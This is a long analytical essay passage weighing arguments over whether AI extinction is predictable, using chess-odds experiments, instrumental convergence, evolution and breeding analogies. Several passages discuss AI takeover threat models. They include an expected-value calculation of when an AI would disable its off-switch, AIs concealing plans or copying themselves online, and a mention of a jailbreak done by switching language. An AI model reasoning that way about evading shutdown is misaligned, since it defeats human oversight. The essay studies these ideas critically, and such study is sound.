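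The prediction also depends on the AI wanting to win. We know that Stockfish's programmers built it to win at chess, but Barnett says that a future AI might not pursue goals at all, or might not want this kind of outcome. Yudkowsky and Soares expect capable AIs to pursue goals, but they think that present methods don't let developers choose which ones. This makes the chess analogy awkward for them, because Yudkowsky could predict Kasparov's win only by knowing what Kasparov was trying to do.

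Finally, Barnett asks what winning means for the loser. Somebody who loses at chess can play again. An AI might "win" by ending up with more resources than humanity has, or by killing everyone, and Barnett considers these very different outcomes. The strong endpoint claim requires that an AI comes out ahead and kills everyone. That cannot be more probable than an AI simply coming out ahead, which could also happen in many ways that leave people alive.

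### Starting without a queen

The Stockfish example also assumes that the two sides start equal. If people discovered a hostile AI early, they would start with control of the armies, the power stations and the computers it runs on. Chess players have long played unequal games, in which the stronger player gives "odds" by removing one of their own pieces before the first move. The results show how large a head start is needed to cancel out a difference in skill.

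titotal (2023), in *When do brains beat brawn in chess*, tried this against Stockfish 14. titotal, a pseudonymous blogger, has a rating of about 1100, and Stockfish's is around 3549. By Elo's formula, titotal's expected score in a normal game is less than one in a million, although the formula is crude for gaps this large. When Stockfish started without its queen, titotal won nine games out of ten, mostly by playing safely and exchanging pieces whenever possible. Turning the formula round, a score of 90 per cent corresponds to a lead of about 380 points, so the missing queen was worth roughly 2,800 points. Without a rook, Stockfish was much harder to beat. titotal lost about 20 games in a row before getting a draw, and played about 30 more before winning one.

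titotal concluded that a large enough difference in resources can defeat any amount of intelligence. That is probably true, but the experiment overstated how easily it happens, because Stockfish looks for the moves that work best against a perfect opponent. If you are a queen down against a perfect opponent, no move works.

Since then, volunteers have adapted Leela Chess Zero, an open-source chess engine, to play against fallible humans from bad positions. In March 2024, an early version using one of the engine's ordinary neural networks played the grandmaster David Navara without one of its knights. It lost, with two wins, two draws and six losses, according to Leela Chess Zero's *Leela vs GM Joel Benjamin* (2025). By December, it had a network trained specially for odds games and beat Awonder Liang, whose rating was almost the same as Navara's, with six wins, seven draws and one loss. By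 Elo's formula, the two results are nearly 280 points apart. The samples are small, but an estimate of a knight's value based on the March match would have been badly wrong by December.

Leela Chess Zero's *Fine tuning lc0 network for odds games* (2024) reports that the specialised network also won 14 of 18 games against another grandmaster, Aleksandr Lenderman, and lost two. Each side had 15 minutes plus 10 seconds a move.

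The bot gets worse if it searches too deeply. *Search-contempt* (2025) puts the limit for the older search method at about 800 positions a move when the bot starts without its queen, 10,000 without a rook and 20,000 without a knight. Larry Kaufman, a grandmaster who runs the bots on his home computers, explains why in *GM Joel Benjamin vs Leela Knight Odds Classical match* (2025). A deeper search finds the answer to every trap, so the engine stops setting traps and plays the move that would delay defeat longest against a perfect opponent. The bot does best when it looks only a little further ahead than the human can. Beating people from a bad position is therefore a somewhat different skill from playing ordinary chess well, and a rating in ordinary chess can be a poor guide to it.

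Joel Benjamin, a former United States champion with a rating a little below 2500, has played the bots at several handicaps. Earlier in the same discussion, on 23 January 2025, Kaufman gave the scores from games where Benjamin had 10 minutes plus 3 seconds a move. The last column uses Elo's formula to convert each score into a rating difference.

| Leela starts without | Benjamin's score | Equivalent rating lead for Benjamin |
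|---|---|---|
| Queen | 94% | +480 |
| Rook, with Benjamin moving first | 43% | −50 |
| Rook | 28% | −160 |
| Knight | 10% | −370 |

So the result depends heavily on the size of the advantage. With an extra knight Benjamin won one game in 77, but with an extra queen he almost always won. *To what extent can humans forecast the impacts of superintelligent AGI?* had argued from the values of the pieces that a grandmaster should reliably crush AlphaZero, DeepMind's chess program, if it started without its queen. Benjamin's results roughly fit this prediction, although he played a different program.

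The essay's forecast looks less safe in faster games. Hikaru Nakamura, one of the best fast players in the world, only drew a match against the bot at bullet chess (about a minute per player for the whole game) when it played without its queen. Kaufman reports in *Hikaru completes trilogy with Leela* that Nakamura also lost to it at blitz (a few minutes each), by 14 to 2 when it played without a knight and by 9.5 to 4.5 when it played without a rook.

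People do much better when they have time to think. In January 2025 Benjamin played eight games against the bot, which started without a knight. He had an hour on his clock plus 30 seconds a move, and Kaufman congratulated him on his victory but called it close. That November, 17 players in Jerusalem played the bot, which started without a rook. They had 90 minutes plus 30 seconds a move, while the bot played at blitz speed. In 31 games they won 5, drew 8 and lost 18, according to Leela Chess Zero's *Leela Odds Tournament in Jerusalem* (2025). A chess program later measured their accuracy at 97 per cent or higher in every game they won.

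With the same handicap, the bot performed like a player rated 2321 in these slow games and like one rated 2909 in blitz against top grandmasters, so the extra time was worth nearly 600 rating points to the humans. The Leela Chess Zero project estimates that in slow games, a player rated about 2400 needs an extra rook for an even match, and one rated about 2600 needs an extra knight.

The most recent results are from March 2026. In Leela Chess Zero's *Leela Odds Challenges on Lichess* (2026), Kaufman describes offering $300 to the first strong player to beat a bot that gave up its queen for one of the human's knights. Grandmasters and international masters (the next title down) played more than 400 blitz games against it at three minutes plus one second a move. Only Jeffery Xiong, a grandmaster with a blitz rating above 2700, came out ahead, by 20 to 14. Kaufman is sure the bot's results would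 get noticeably worse with every minute added to the human's clock.

The records from casual online games are less reliable. According to *Some data from LeelaPieceOdds*, they probably overstate the bot's strength, because people who start winning tend to stop or move on to a harder handicap, while people who lose keep trying. One reader, who had played perhaps 15 games of ordinary chess, eventually beat the bot when it started without its bishops and knights. The reader thought that with so few pieces, the bot had too few options to escape every exchange. titotal had beaten Stockfish in much the same way, by trading off the pieces it could have used for tricks.

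It is hard to say what this implies for AI. The real world offers far more options than a chessboard, and titotal accepts that secrets, new technology and betrayal would all favour the more intelligent side. Barak and Edelman's point about chaos suggests a smaller advantage, since clever long-range plans help less if nobody can see far ahead. Blitz games would be the better comparison if a conflict with an AI were over in hours, and slow games if people could see it coming for years. This question of timing is close to the one that divides the discontinuity and gradualist views.

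The odds games are evidence against treating an AI's victory as certain from any starting position, and against assuming that people are safe because they start with more. Most strong players would once have said that a rook's advantage was enough to beat anybody, and it took many games to find out when it isn't. The bots had played over a million by December 2025. People can't learn the value of their head start over a superintelligence this way, because they would have to lose to one repeatedly.

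### When nobody knows the goal

Yudkowsky and Soares appeal to instrumental convergence to answer the complaint that we don't know what a superintelligence would want. They argue that if very different goals call for the same means, a forecaster doesn't need to know the exact goal.

Suppose someone has secretly changed the chess engine Stockfish so that it tries to get a knight to the far corner of the board and keep it there, instead of trying to checkmate its opponent. An observer who doesn't know this can still expect it to take undefended pieces and protect its own king, because having more pieces makes almost any goal on the board easier to achieve, and being checkmated ends the game. The same would be true if the secret goal were to promote three pawns.

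Some goals are exceptions, such as losing as quickly as possible, but a programmer would have to be rather perverse to choose them. So the reply answers the demand for an exact goal fairly well, provided the AI has goals of the relevant kind. It tells us less about what happens to the opponent. Once the knight is safely in its corner, the modified Stockfish might leave the opponent's remaining pieces alone, or it might capture them all in case they ever threatened the knight. To predict which, we would have to know how secure its goal requires the knight to be and what it would lose by making the extra captures.

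The chess argument is strongest against people who say they won't worry about superintelligence until somebody explains exactly how it would defeat us. Mr. G could reasonably expect to lose to Kasparov without knowing which move would beat him. If a superintelligence wanted something that required defeating humanity, and our head start was not too large, we should expect it to succeed by means we hadn't thought of. We can't learn from a chess rating whether it would want such a thing, because that depends on how AIs come to have their goals.

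## Why would different paths of AI development lead to the same outcome?

Barnett agrees that chemists can often predict how a reaction ends without knowing the steps, because they have strong reasons from theory and experiment to expect an equilibrium. He has yet to see a convincing reason to think that advanced AI also has a single, easily predicted equilibrium that hardly depends on how people develop the technology. Even if it does, he says, showing that everybody is dead in that equilibrium would take more evidence.

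MIRI argues that capable AIs with almost any goal would seek the same means, become more coherent and improve themselves. It also argues that people would survive under very few of the goals these AIs might have, and that somebody will eventually build superintelligence as long as companies spend billions of dollars on trying. If all these claims are right, different paths of AI development would lead to the same outcome.

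### The same means for almost any goal

The argument for instrumental convergence starts from the work that AI companies want to sell, which includes plans that take months. Such plans keep running into obstacles, so a machine that reliably completes them has to be good at getting around obstacles and has to keep trying. MIRI thinks this persistence is essentially the same as having a goal. If an AI is trying to move a ball up a hill, a person in its way is an obstacle, just like a wall. Even without a survival instinct, the AI would also treat anyone who tries to shut it down or change its goal as an obstacle, because being shut down or given a different goal would make the ball less likely to reach the top.

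Suppose an AI has a 60 per cent chance of finishing its task while people can switch it off, and a 90 per cent chance if it first disables the switch. If people catch it trying, they shut it down and the task fails. If the AI expects them to catch it half the time, trying gives it a 45 per cent chance of success (0.5 × 90), so it does better to leave the switch alone. If it expects them to catch it one time in ten, trying gives it an 81 per cent chance, so it does better to try. With the same goal, the AI does better to try whenever the risk of being caught is below a third.

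This is one reason people who hold the discontinuity view learn so little from the good behaviour of weak AIs. But the calculation assumes that the AI cares only about its task. If it also cared enough about staying under human control, it would leave the switch alone however small the risk. The kind of task matters too. One participant in MIRI's online discussions pointed out that programs that play Pac-Man also pursue a goal, but their best strategies are harmless.

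MIRI describes three ways in which convergent behaviour could kill everyone, none of which requires the AI to hate anybody. An AI could take the land, energy and matter that people need. It could kill people because they might build a second superintelligence with different goals. Or it could kill them as a side effect, if its factories multiplied so fast that their waste heat made the Earth uninhabitable.

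### The pit of generality

In September 2021 Jaan Tallinn, a founding engineer of Skype who funds work on AI risk, sent Yudkowsky comments on his debates with other researchers. In Tallinn's picture of Yudkowsky's view, the space of possible thinking machines contains a "pit of generality". An AI that gets close enough to the edge falls in, meaning that it keeps improving until it is a superintelligence.

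Yudkowsky accepted most of this picture. He thought an AI well above the level of John von Neumann, one of the quickest mathematicians of the twentieth century, would very likely improve itself the rest of the way, unless its makers had got it to accept correction. Such an AI could read its own code and test changes on copies of itself. He became less sure the further an AI was below von Neumann's level, but he put this down to his own ignorance and did not treat it as evidence that AI must far surpass humans before it can improve itself that way.

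The two men agreed to separate the slide, the edge and the fall. During the slide, people improve AI by giving it more computing power or better methods. Yudkowsky could believe that the slide would take months or perhaps a couple of years, but his theory implied little about its speed. He was confident only that an AI that slid far enough would go over the edge, and he did not expect the fall to take years.

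He also didn't specify many details of the scenario. An AI might plot openly for a while before realising it should hide its plans. He thought it more likely than not that an AI would see the advantage of taking over before it saw the advantage of concealment. It might copy itself onto the internet early, or wait in the laboratory until it was almost certain to win. He thought the order of events could change in many ways without changing the outcome.

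Tallinn suggested that other researchers might accept the same long-run outcome but expect a slow, messy path to it, with many chances to steer. Yudkowsky agreed that half-capable AIs might affect the world for an extended period, but he couldn't recall a historical episode in which slow and messy events had given well-meaning people time to put everything right. The effort to protect the ozone layer seems a fair candidate. Chemists warned in 1974 that some industrial gases would damage it, and governments agreed to limit those gases in 1987. However, an AI might resist attempts to control it, which the gases could not do.

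The argument that different paths converge applies only to AI's abilities, so it supports only the weaker claim that AI will become superintelligent, whatever its goals. A superintelligence that wanted people to flourish would also fit that prediction.

### Lottery tickets and antipredictions

In *Disjunctions, Antipredictions, Etc* (2008), Yudkowsky describes an Australian who told a television interviewer that his chances in a new lottery were fifty-fifty, because either he would win or he wouldn't. The man gave equal weight to winning, which covers one combination of balls, and losing, which covers millions. Yudkowsky calls the forecast that the man will lose an antiprediction. It would sound overconfident only to someone who pays far too much attention to one small part of the possibilities.

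Another of his examples is that aliens won't look like humans. This rules out only a tiny share of the bodies aliens could have, though it may seem a bold and specific claim to television viewers, who have seen many aliens with two arms, two legs and five fingers on each hand. MIRI reasons the same way about the goals of a superintelligence. We don't know which goal it would have, but most possible goals would be very bad for us, so our ignorance doesn't make a good outcome as likely as a bad one.

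To reason like this, we need to know how to count the possibilities. Every lottery combination has the same chance of being drawn, but nobody knows of a similar rule for aliens or goals. An example in Yudkowsky's essay shows how much the counting matters. He suggests that if an AI improves explosively from below human level to far above it, this will probably take either less than a week or more than a century, because the range between them is a narrow target.

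The range from a week to a century is narrow if we count in powers of ten. Yudkowsky's scale begins at the Planck time, about 5 × 10⁻⁴⁴ seconds, and there are about 61 powers of ten between that and the age of the universe. Less than four of them lie between a week and a century. If we spread our belief evenly over the powers of ten, that range gets about 6 per cent and anything shorter than a week gets about 80 per cent. Spreading it evenly over seconds also treats the possibilities equally, but gives anything shorter than a century a chance of less than one in 100 million. Yudkowsky himself called his version of the argument about timescales pretty naive.

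Developers don't choose an AI's goals at random, so the small share of goals that leave people alive is decisive only if developers can't aim for those goals. A good darts player hits the inner bull far more often than its share of the scoring area, about 0.14 per cent, would suggest. A commenter on Yudkowsky's essay made a related point about humour, which Yudkowsky had expected aliens to lack. A trait that is useful to many kinds of mind will be more common than a count of possible minds suggests.

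A critic of *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* raised the same problem in a 2025 online argument, writing that nobody had justified any particular way of weighting the "space of goals". The critic added that today's language models are very general and mostly want to be helpful. MIRI answers that developers can only reward behaviour they can see, so an AI may learn which answers they like without coming to share their values. This is a serious reply, but it is an argument about training, and the lottery comparison does not support it.

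### What can happen and what comes first

The critic was arguing with Raymond Arnold, a supporter of the book who works on the forum LessWrong. Arnold defended a careful version of the saying that whatever can happen eventually will. He argued that something possible will probably happen on a reasonable timescale if some process is steering towards it and nothing is steering against it. When many engineers work on a soluble problem, they have some chance of solving it each day, and they can build on one another's partial successes. Based on this argument alone, he could say only that superintelligence would probably arrive within hundreds of years, or possibly a thousand, but he expects it much sooner for other reasons.

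The critic accepted the argument for superintelligence but pointed out that it works just as well for safe superintelligence, which physics also permits and people are trying to build. Nobody is trying to build the kind that kills everyone. Two outcomes can also both be possible when only one can happen, just as a baby's first word might be "Mama" or "Papa" but not both.

If the first superintelligence determines what happens afterwards, the outcome depends on which kind comes first. Suppose that in each year until one is built, there is a 6 per cent chance that the first one arrives and is lethal, and a 2 per cent chance that it arrives and is safe. The lethal kind then comes first with probability 6 / (6 + 2), or 75 per cent. If investment doubles and both chances double with it, superintelligence arrives sooner, but that probability is still 75 per cent. More money makes the outcome worse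 only if it raises the lethal chance by a larger factor than the safe one, for example by leaving less time for safety research.

Arnold could answer that a safe first attempt wouldn't end the danger, because a less careful company could build a lethal superintelligence the next year. If each new superintelligence had an independent 1 per cent chance of killing everyone, the chance of that happening would be about 63 per cent over a hundred of them. But the early, safe ones might prevent people from building dangerous ones. We can't tell from the saying whether they would.

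### Does doom need many steps or only one?

Critics often describe doom as a chain of events that must all happen, while MIRI's writers more often describe many routes to it, any one of which would be enough. In his 2008 essay, Yudkowsky said that claims that can come true in several ways are more probable but can sound weak. He quoted the observation that prosecutors rarely tell a jury that the defendant killed either for money, or for love, or for revenge, even if they have good evidence for each motive.

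A forecast that requires five steps, each with an 80 per cent chance if the earlier ones have happened, has a probability of 0.8⁵, or about 33 per cent. Suppose instead that five independent routes lead to the same outcome, each with a 30 per cent chance of working. Only one has to work, as with the parallel approaches of the Manhattan Project, so the chance of reaching the outcome is about 83 per cent.

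MIRI's *The basic reasons I expect AGI ruin* (2023) uses the argument from many routes. Artificial general intelligence (AGI) usually means AI that can do most intellectual work about as well as people. MIRI claims that AGI could quickly outperform human scientists and engineers because it would have several advantages, any one of which would be enough. It could think faster, be much better at mathematics or run on more hardware. Training a model also takes far more computing power than running it, so whoever trains the first AGI could probably run a great many copies.

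These routes all lead to greater ability, but none leads to extinction unless the AI's goals put it in conflict with people. If all five routes in the calculation depend on one premise, and we give that premise a 50 per cent chance, the total falls from 83 per cent to about 42 per cent. Five more routes would raise it only to 49 per cent, and no number of routes could raise it above 50 per cent.

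MIRI's staff have also set out their case as a list of premises, after the philosopher David Chalmers asked for one. The premises are that AIs capable of advanced science will not value human survival by default, that those that don't value it will want to kill everyone if they can, that early ones will be strong enough to do so, and that no breakthrough in safety research or international cooperation will come first. The argument needs all of these premises, even if there are many ways for an AI to become powerful.

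But splitting an event into steps can make almost anything look unlikely. Yudkowsky calls this the multiple-stage fallacy. People who commit it tend to give each step a modest probability and forget that the later steps may become much more likely if the early ones happen. If the five steps have chances of 80, 90, 95, 95 and 95 per cent, each given the ones before it, the chance of all five is 62 per cent. The same method can make survival look unlikely. Soares thinks that most possible outcomes are ruinous and that people would have to follow a narrow course to avoid ruin. If survival requires five things to go right, each with an 80 per cent chance, it has a 33 per cent chance.

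*Max Harms's Shortform*, by a researcher at MIRI, discusses Bensinger's reply to the philosopher Will MacAskill's review of the book, and MacAskill's answer. Bensinger argued that the case for racing to superintelligence also depends on several things being true. He thought it hard to be more than 90 per cent confident in all of them together, which leaves at least a 10 per cent chance of ruin. MacAskill answered that the book does not claim a 10 per cent chance, and that he had not been arguing against one. I think MacAskill is right about how predictable the endpoint is, though a 10 per cent chance of ruin would be a very good reason not to race.

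Lists of bad scenarios can mislead in a similar way. *It's 2030 and we fucked up. How did it happen?* (2026) assumes that the transition to AGI has gone very badly, for the United States or for humanity, and considers several scenarios that could have led there. This is a sensible way to prepare for trouble, but because the bad outcome is assumed, the number of scenarios doesn't tell us how likely that outcome is. An outcome that is very bad for one country could also fall far short of extinction.

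### How the path could fix the goals

Arnold expects the first dangerous AI to have a jumble of impulses, as people do, rather than one clear goal. Its developers would have trained some of these impulses into it deliberately. For example, it might be inclined both to obey its safeguards and to try new strategies whenever the old ones fail, and these inclinations would sometimes conflict. He expects the AI to notice and resolve such conflicts as it gets better at examining its own thinking, because they would waste its resources.

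The usual example of that cost is an AI whose preferences run in a circle. If it prefers A to B, B to C and C to A, a trader can charge it a penny for each swap, and after three swaps it has what it started with and is three pennies poorer. To stop losing money, it has to give up one of the three preferences. It will like A best if it gives up preferring C to A, B best if it gives up preferring A to B, and C best if it gives up preferring B to C. Pressure towards coherence removes the circle but doesn't determine which option the AI will like best.

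Arnold accepts that the result could depend on the path, just as someone who wants both to eat ice cream and to lose weight could resolve that conflict in different ways. But he expects an AI to find extra resources useful however it settles its goals, so it might start acquiring them before its goals are settled. He also expects its final goals to conflict with ours. The critic objects that an AI can get better at thinking without merging its drives into a single goal, and sees no reason to think a single goal would probably be lethal.

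Another participant thought that Arnold's story gave too little weight to an AI's surroundings. People mostly work out their values among friends and communities, who reveal some conflicts and suggest ways to settle them. An AI's values might similarly come to reflect the people and controls around it. Arnold replied that AIs lack the social instincts that make people respond this way, and that he doesn't expect them to give themselves those instincts. A third participant mentioned Jeremy Bentham as someone who did more than copy the people around him, since he came to believe that animal welfare matters and that homosexuality isn't wrong.

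MIRI's own account of instrumental convergence implies that the path of development affects an AI's final values. If a powerful AI resists any change to its goals, it will keep whatever goals it had when it became powerful enough to resist. Those goals could depend on which training method came first, how carefully the company tested its systems, and whether governments had made the company slow down.

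A commenter sympathetic to the book makes much the same point under *Contra Collier on IABIED* (2025). In the commenter's view, some minds would examine themselves and see nothing to change, and each of these is probably surrounded by similar minds that would gradually change into it. The commenter calls each such group a basin and thinks developers are now choosing which basin AI will end up in. If so, AI has several possible end points, and we have to know something about the path to predict which one it will reach.

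MIRI can accept nearly all of this. If almost every basin contains goals incompatible with human survival, humans go extinct on almost any path, even though the path determines the AI's final values. Similarly, nobody can predict the percentage of red balls in Pólya's urn, except that it won't be exactly 50. To use this defence, MIRI must again show that developers won't be able to steer AI into one of the few good basins.

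### Collier's review

Clara Collier, who edits the magazine *Asterisk*, also worries about superintelligence, but she thinks Yudkowsky and Soares's book leaves important premises undefended. In *More Was Possible* (2025), she reads the book as saying that humanity gets only one attempt at making superintelligence safe. She argues that this makes sense only if earlier AIs can't teach us much about superintelligence, which requires AI to jump suddenly from below human level to far above it. Yudkowsky and Soares give this jump two sentences in their introduction.

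She also objects that their conclusion has stayed the same while the technology changed. In 2006 Yudkowsky assumed that programmers would write an AI's code by hand, and he expected its values to change drastically as it improved itself. The 2025 book says that AIs will have alien values because developers grow them through training and can't specify their goals. We should expect the forecast to survive a change of technology if AI has an attractor, but also if the forecasters had made up their minds in advance, so its survival isn't much evidence for either explanation. We can instead check whether the new technology has weakened any premise. Collier thinks it may have, because developers now train AIs on human writing, which carries human values and ways of thinking.

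Harms replies in *Contra Collier on IABIED* (2025) that the argument in *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* (IABIED) doesn't need a sudden jump or a single AI. In the book's own story, the AI can't improve itself very much until it has defeated humanity. Harms also quotes the book's claim that events could unfold in many ways, but that these "all lead to the same place" once a story like the book's has started.

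Harms compares superintelligence to an asteroid found so late that people get only one attempt to deflect it, even if they know a lot about spacecraft that will help them. He grants that working on weaker AIs would teach researchers useful things, but denies that it would give them experience with an AI able to take over the world.

I think having only one attempt is less decisive than Harms suggests. Apollo 11's crew also had only one attempt at their landing, but Apollo 10's crew had rehearsed almost everything down to about 15 kilometres above the Moon. How much a single attempt should worry us depends on how closely the rehearsals resemble it, and gradualists expect a much closer resemblance than MIRI does.

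In her reply below Harms's essay, Collier admitted that her language about explosive self-improvement had been too strong, but she still thought the book's argument needed a large gap between the first dangerous AI and earlier systems. She also rejected the idea that there is some level of intelligence at which an AI can take over the world. She thought this would depend on how people and other AIs respond, and on problems that intelligence alone may not solve. Biologists had told her that the kind of bioengineering in MIRI's stories would take many slow experiments.

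Another participant thought that people would eventually lose control even if progress were gradual. For a while, human chess players working with computers were stronger than computers alone, but now the humans only add mistakes. This is a good reason to expect machines to make more and more of the important decisions, but we can't predict from it what they will decide.

The participants also disagreed about what past failures show. The book points out that companies trained their chatbots in English to refuse to give methamphetamine recipes, but in 2024 users could still get them by asking in Portuguese. Collier replied that developers had fixed most of the important failures, or could have with more effort. She thought a stronger case for technical difficulty would have to show that superintelligence demands a much higher standard of success. She considered that claim reasonable, but said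 a list of past failures could not establish it.

### The premise that carries the most weight

Nearly all of MIRI's argument would apply equally to a superintelligence that wanted people to live well. It too would want resources, protect itself, resist changes to its goals and try to become more capable. MIRI implicitly acknowledges this when it predicts these behaviours "at least if developers fail to align their systems", meaning give them the goals that people intend. The argument is a reason to expect that a superintelligence will get what it wants. Whether people survive depends mainly on whether anyone can give the first superintelligences suitable goals in time.

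The probability of extinction depends heavily on how likely developers are to fail at aligning superintelligence, as some invented numbers illustrate. Suppose there is a 95 per cent chance that somebody builds superintelligence this century if governments don't stop it, and a 90 per cent chance that one with unintended goals would kill everyone. If developers have a 95 per cent chance of failing to align it, the probability of extinction is 0.95 × 0.90 × 0.95, or about 81 per cent. If they have a 20 per cent chance of failing, it is about 17 per cent. The first result fits the claim that Barnett rejects, and the second fits his own estimate. This one premise could therefore explain the difference, although he may doubt the others as well.

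After Collier's reply, Harms agreed that the book doesn't show that we would certainly die, and he mentioned path dependence as one reason. He still thinks it may be an easy call that a godlike superintelligence with the wrong goals would crush us, but not what researchers will know about alignment when somebody first builds one. Another participant called it a "medium call" that alignment research will fall behind, and took seriously the possibility that making AIs safer will also make them more useful, which would give companies a commercial reason to do it.

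## What does evolution show about predictable outcomes?

Human evolution is the only known case in which a mindless process produced beings that can build spacecraft. Yudkowsky and Soares take it as evidence that a new kind of mind can gain power suddenly, and that its goals can end up far from what the process that shaped it selected for. Christiano and other critics think AI development differs from natural selection in ways that weaken both conclusions.

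### From handaxes to nuclear power

The ancestors of humans and chimpanzees split about six or seven million years ago, a short time by evolutionary standards, so natural selection can't have added very many genes since then. In a debate with Christiano in September 2021, Yudkowsky said that chimpanzees have at least 95 per cent of the human brain's technology but not 10 per cent of our effect on the environment. Natural selection had shaped human brains for chipping handaxes and outwitting rivals, but they could also design nuclear power plants, which none of our ancestors had needed to do. Yudkowsky infers that a small change to some minds produces a very wide range of new abilities, and that AI developers could come across such a change too.

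He also compares self-improvement with a nuclear chain reaction. A reactor's multiplication factor is the average number of neutrons in one generation for each neutron in the generation before. After 10,000 generations, a single neutron has on average fewer than 0.0001 descendants if the factor is 0.999, and about 22,000 if it is 1.001. A slow increase of 0.2 per cent can therefore turn a reaction that dies out into one that grows exponentially. Gradual improvement can have sudden effects in the same way, though we can't learn from a reactor whether AI has a threshold of this kind.

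In *Evolution provides no evidence for the sharp left turn*, Pope rejects a related argument, that AI training might produce something that improves much faster than the training itself. The argument is based on human evolution, in which natural selection built brains that learn during a lifetime, and this learning then improved human abilities far faster than natural selection could. In Pope's account, nearly everything an individual learned died with them for most of prehistory, and human abilities took off once culture let people keep what others had learned. AI developers already keep what their systems learn, so he sees no similar gain for AI from preserving learning that was being lost.

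Natural selection favours genes whose carriers leave more descendants, but it produced people who want sex and sweet food. Once they had the technology, they invented condoms and sucralose, which satisfy those wants without producing children or supplying calories. The fourth chapter of *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, "You Don't Get What You Train For", argues that an AI trained to be helpful could likewise end up wanting things that coincided with helpfulness only during training.

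### What natural selection rewarded

Christiano accepts that human abilities jumped, but he thinks this happened because natural selection had hardly favoured those abilities before. A chimpanzee gains little from being slightly better at technology or at passing on knowledge, so there may have been simple changes that would have made chimpanzees much better at both. Natural selection doesn't favour a skill because it will matter to an animal's distant descendants. It also acts mostly on individuals, while the benefits of shared knowledge go largely to the group. *Continuing the takeoffs debate* quotes this argument and then criticises it.

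On this account, traits that are selected for improve smoothly, while other traits can change abruptly. AI companies select for usefulness from the start, so Christiano expects usefulness to grow smoothly.

The essay splits his argument into two claims. It gives 50 per cent confidence to the claim that simple changes would have made chimpanzees or other animals much better at accumulating culture, and 30 per cent to the claim that AI developers will continually pursue every simple, powerful improvement. If the claims are independent, the probability that both are true is 15 per cent. But the essay warns that the claims are very hard to pin down, and that AI progress could also be smooth for some other reason.

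The essay considers three explanations for why chimpanzees never developed much culture. It gives a 45 per cent probability to Christiano's explanation, that natural selection didn't directly favour culture, 40 per cent to the possibility that culture wasn't much use to animals with chimpanzees' other abilities, and 15 per cent to the possibility that cultural skills were too complex for them to acquire.

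Arithmetic based on work by Lewis and Laland shows how culture could suddenly become useful. If each learner copies a skill correctly with probability p, the skill passes through an average of 1 / (1 − p) individuals before somebody gets it wrong. That average is 10 when p is 90 per cent, 20 when it is 95 per cent and 100 when it is 99 per cent. Culture could therefore have become much more valuable quickly, even if animals' memory and social skills improved steadily. If AI has similar combinations of skills, it could still improve suddenly when developers always select for usefulness.

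Developers could also overlook something simple for a long time. After Marvin Minsky and Seymour Papert published *Perceptrons* in 1969, much of the field dismissed neural networks, the technology behind today's AI. Developers may also be selecting for usefulness less directly than Christiano supposes, because they often train on tasks that are easy to measure and hope that the skills carry over to others. But the essay points out that people can fill the gaps in an AI's abilities, so an AI can be valuable at work while it is still bad at parts of the job, whereas a wild animal has to do everything for itself. This is a good reason to expect AI's economic value to grow more smoothly than an animal's success.

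Yudkowsky conceded in the 2021 debate that progress should look at least somewhat different when people are aiming for general ability. But he objected that Christiano had shown only that AI might develop differently from humans, then assumed it would develop smoothly. The objection is fair, though Yudkowsky's own inference has a similar gap. The existence of humans shows that a small change can open up many abilities, but not that developers will find such a change before they build a long series of less general systems.

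### Breeding

Christiano responds to the argument about goals by pointing out that developers deliberately shape an AI's training, whereas nobody shaped human evolution. In *Where I agree and disagree with Eliezer* (2022), he suggests that animal breeding is a better comparison. He thinks that if someone bred people for friendliness and corrigibility (a willingness to accept correction), they would quite likely have both traits across the present range of human behaviour. If the smartest of these friendly people carefully continued the breeding, he thinks it would plausibly stop working only at a level far beyond current human abilities.

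Christiano calls this conclusion tentative, and the same essay says powerful AI has a good chance of permanently disempowering humanity. So he offers the breeding comparison as an objection to Yudkowsky's confidence, not as proof that AI is safe.

*Selective breeding as a better analogy for gradient descent* compares dog breeding to gradient descent, which trains a neural network by repeatedly adjusting its internal numbers to reduce its errors. Breeders choose the conditions their animals must succeed in, much as AI companies choose the text a model learns from and the behaviour they reward. Over some ten thousand years, dogs acquired smaller adrenal glands and lower resting levels of the stress hormone cortisol than wolves. Many modern breeds hardly ever attack people unprompted, and most breeds that do were bred for aggression.

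The essay argues that AI developers have more control than breeders do. A breeder must wait for a useful mutation, while gradient descent can adjust every number in a network in response to each example. A language model can also represent the idea of a perfect companion in detail, which dogs' genes can't do. In *How human-like do safe AI motivations need to be?*, Joe Carlsmith makes the related point that natural selection could not make people care about spreading their genes as such, because until recently nobody had the concept. He argues that AIs, by contrast, will plausibly have concepts such as honesty early in their development. Both essays accept that an AI could understand such a concept without caring about it.

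In *My objections to "We're all gonna die with Eliezer Yudkowsky"*, Pope answers the ice cream example by arguing that our ancestors had no ice cream, so natural selection could not penalise a taste for it. Developers can penalise an AI when they see it doing something they don't want.

Even supporters of the dog comparison don't find it wholly reassuring. *Selective breeding as a better analogy for gradient descent* describes a hypothetical superintelligence with a dog's psychology, which might fill the world with thriving dogs and ideal owners while ignoring or even killing existing people.

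Neither Yudkowsky nor Soares appears to have published a direct reply to the breeding comparison, although Yudkowsky called Christiano's essay a solid contribution overall. After the book came out, a critic found no reply on its website and asked MIRI for one. On that website, *Resources for Chapter 4* lists the difference between gradient descent and natural selection among the questions it skips, on the grounds that the chapter covers them implicitly.

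A member of MIRI's staff answered the critic, but stressed that neither man had seen or commented on the answer. The staff member pointed out that tigers are bright orange because the animals they hunt can't easily tell orange from green. Natural selection made tigers hard for deer to see, but didn't limit how visible they were to anyone else. Developers' tests similarly constrain only what they measure. Even dog breeders, who start from a familiar animal and know what they want, have produced pugs that struggle to breathe.

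The critic replied that the rest doesn't vary freely, because neural networks tend to learn simple rules that fit their examples, and developers can supply billions of examples. The critic thought MIRI should explain why the simplest rule would be dangerous. The staff member agreed that networks tend to learn simple rules but thought this tendency was too weak to solve the problem, and doubted that developers know which examples to choose.

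Another participant in MIRI's online discussions objected that no dog ever gets the chance to rule the world. Developers can't realistically test how an AI would behave if it could take over, just as nobody could find out what a man would do as emperor of the galaxy by telling him he was one. Christiano answers a related objection by saying that developers can keep training an AI as its intelligence gradually increases, so it never has to make one drastic leap. Continued training helps more with the AI's growing intelligence than with its growing power.

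The breeding comparison also assumes that people decide which AIs get copied. Quillette's *Why AI Is Not About to Go Feral* (2026) argues that selection doesn't by itself make AIs selfish, and that the outcome depends on the selection pressures and who controls reproduction. It also reports a warning by Müller, Steels and Szathmáry that AI capable of evolving might become risky long before it was superintelligent. If AIs began to copy themselves without permission, natural selection would again be the closer comparison. *The Selfish Machine* finds it plausible that aliens who evolved by natural selection would share human vices such as selfishness and a hunger for power.

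### Could anyone have forecast us?

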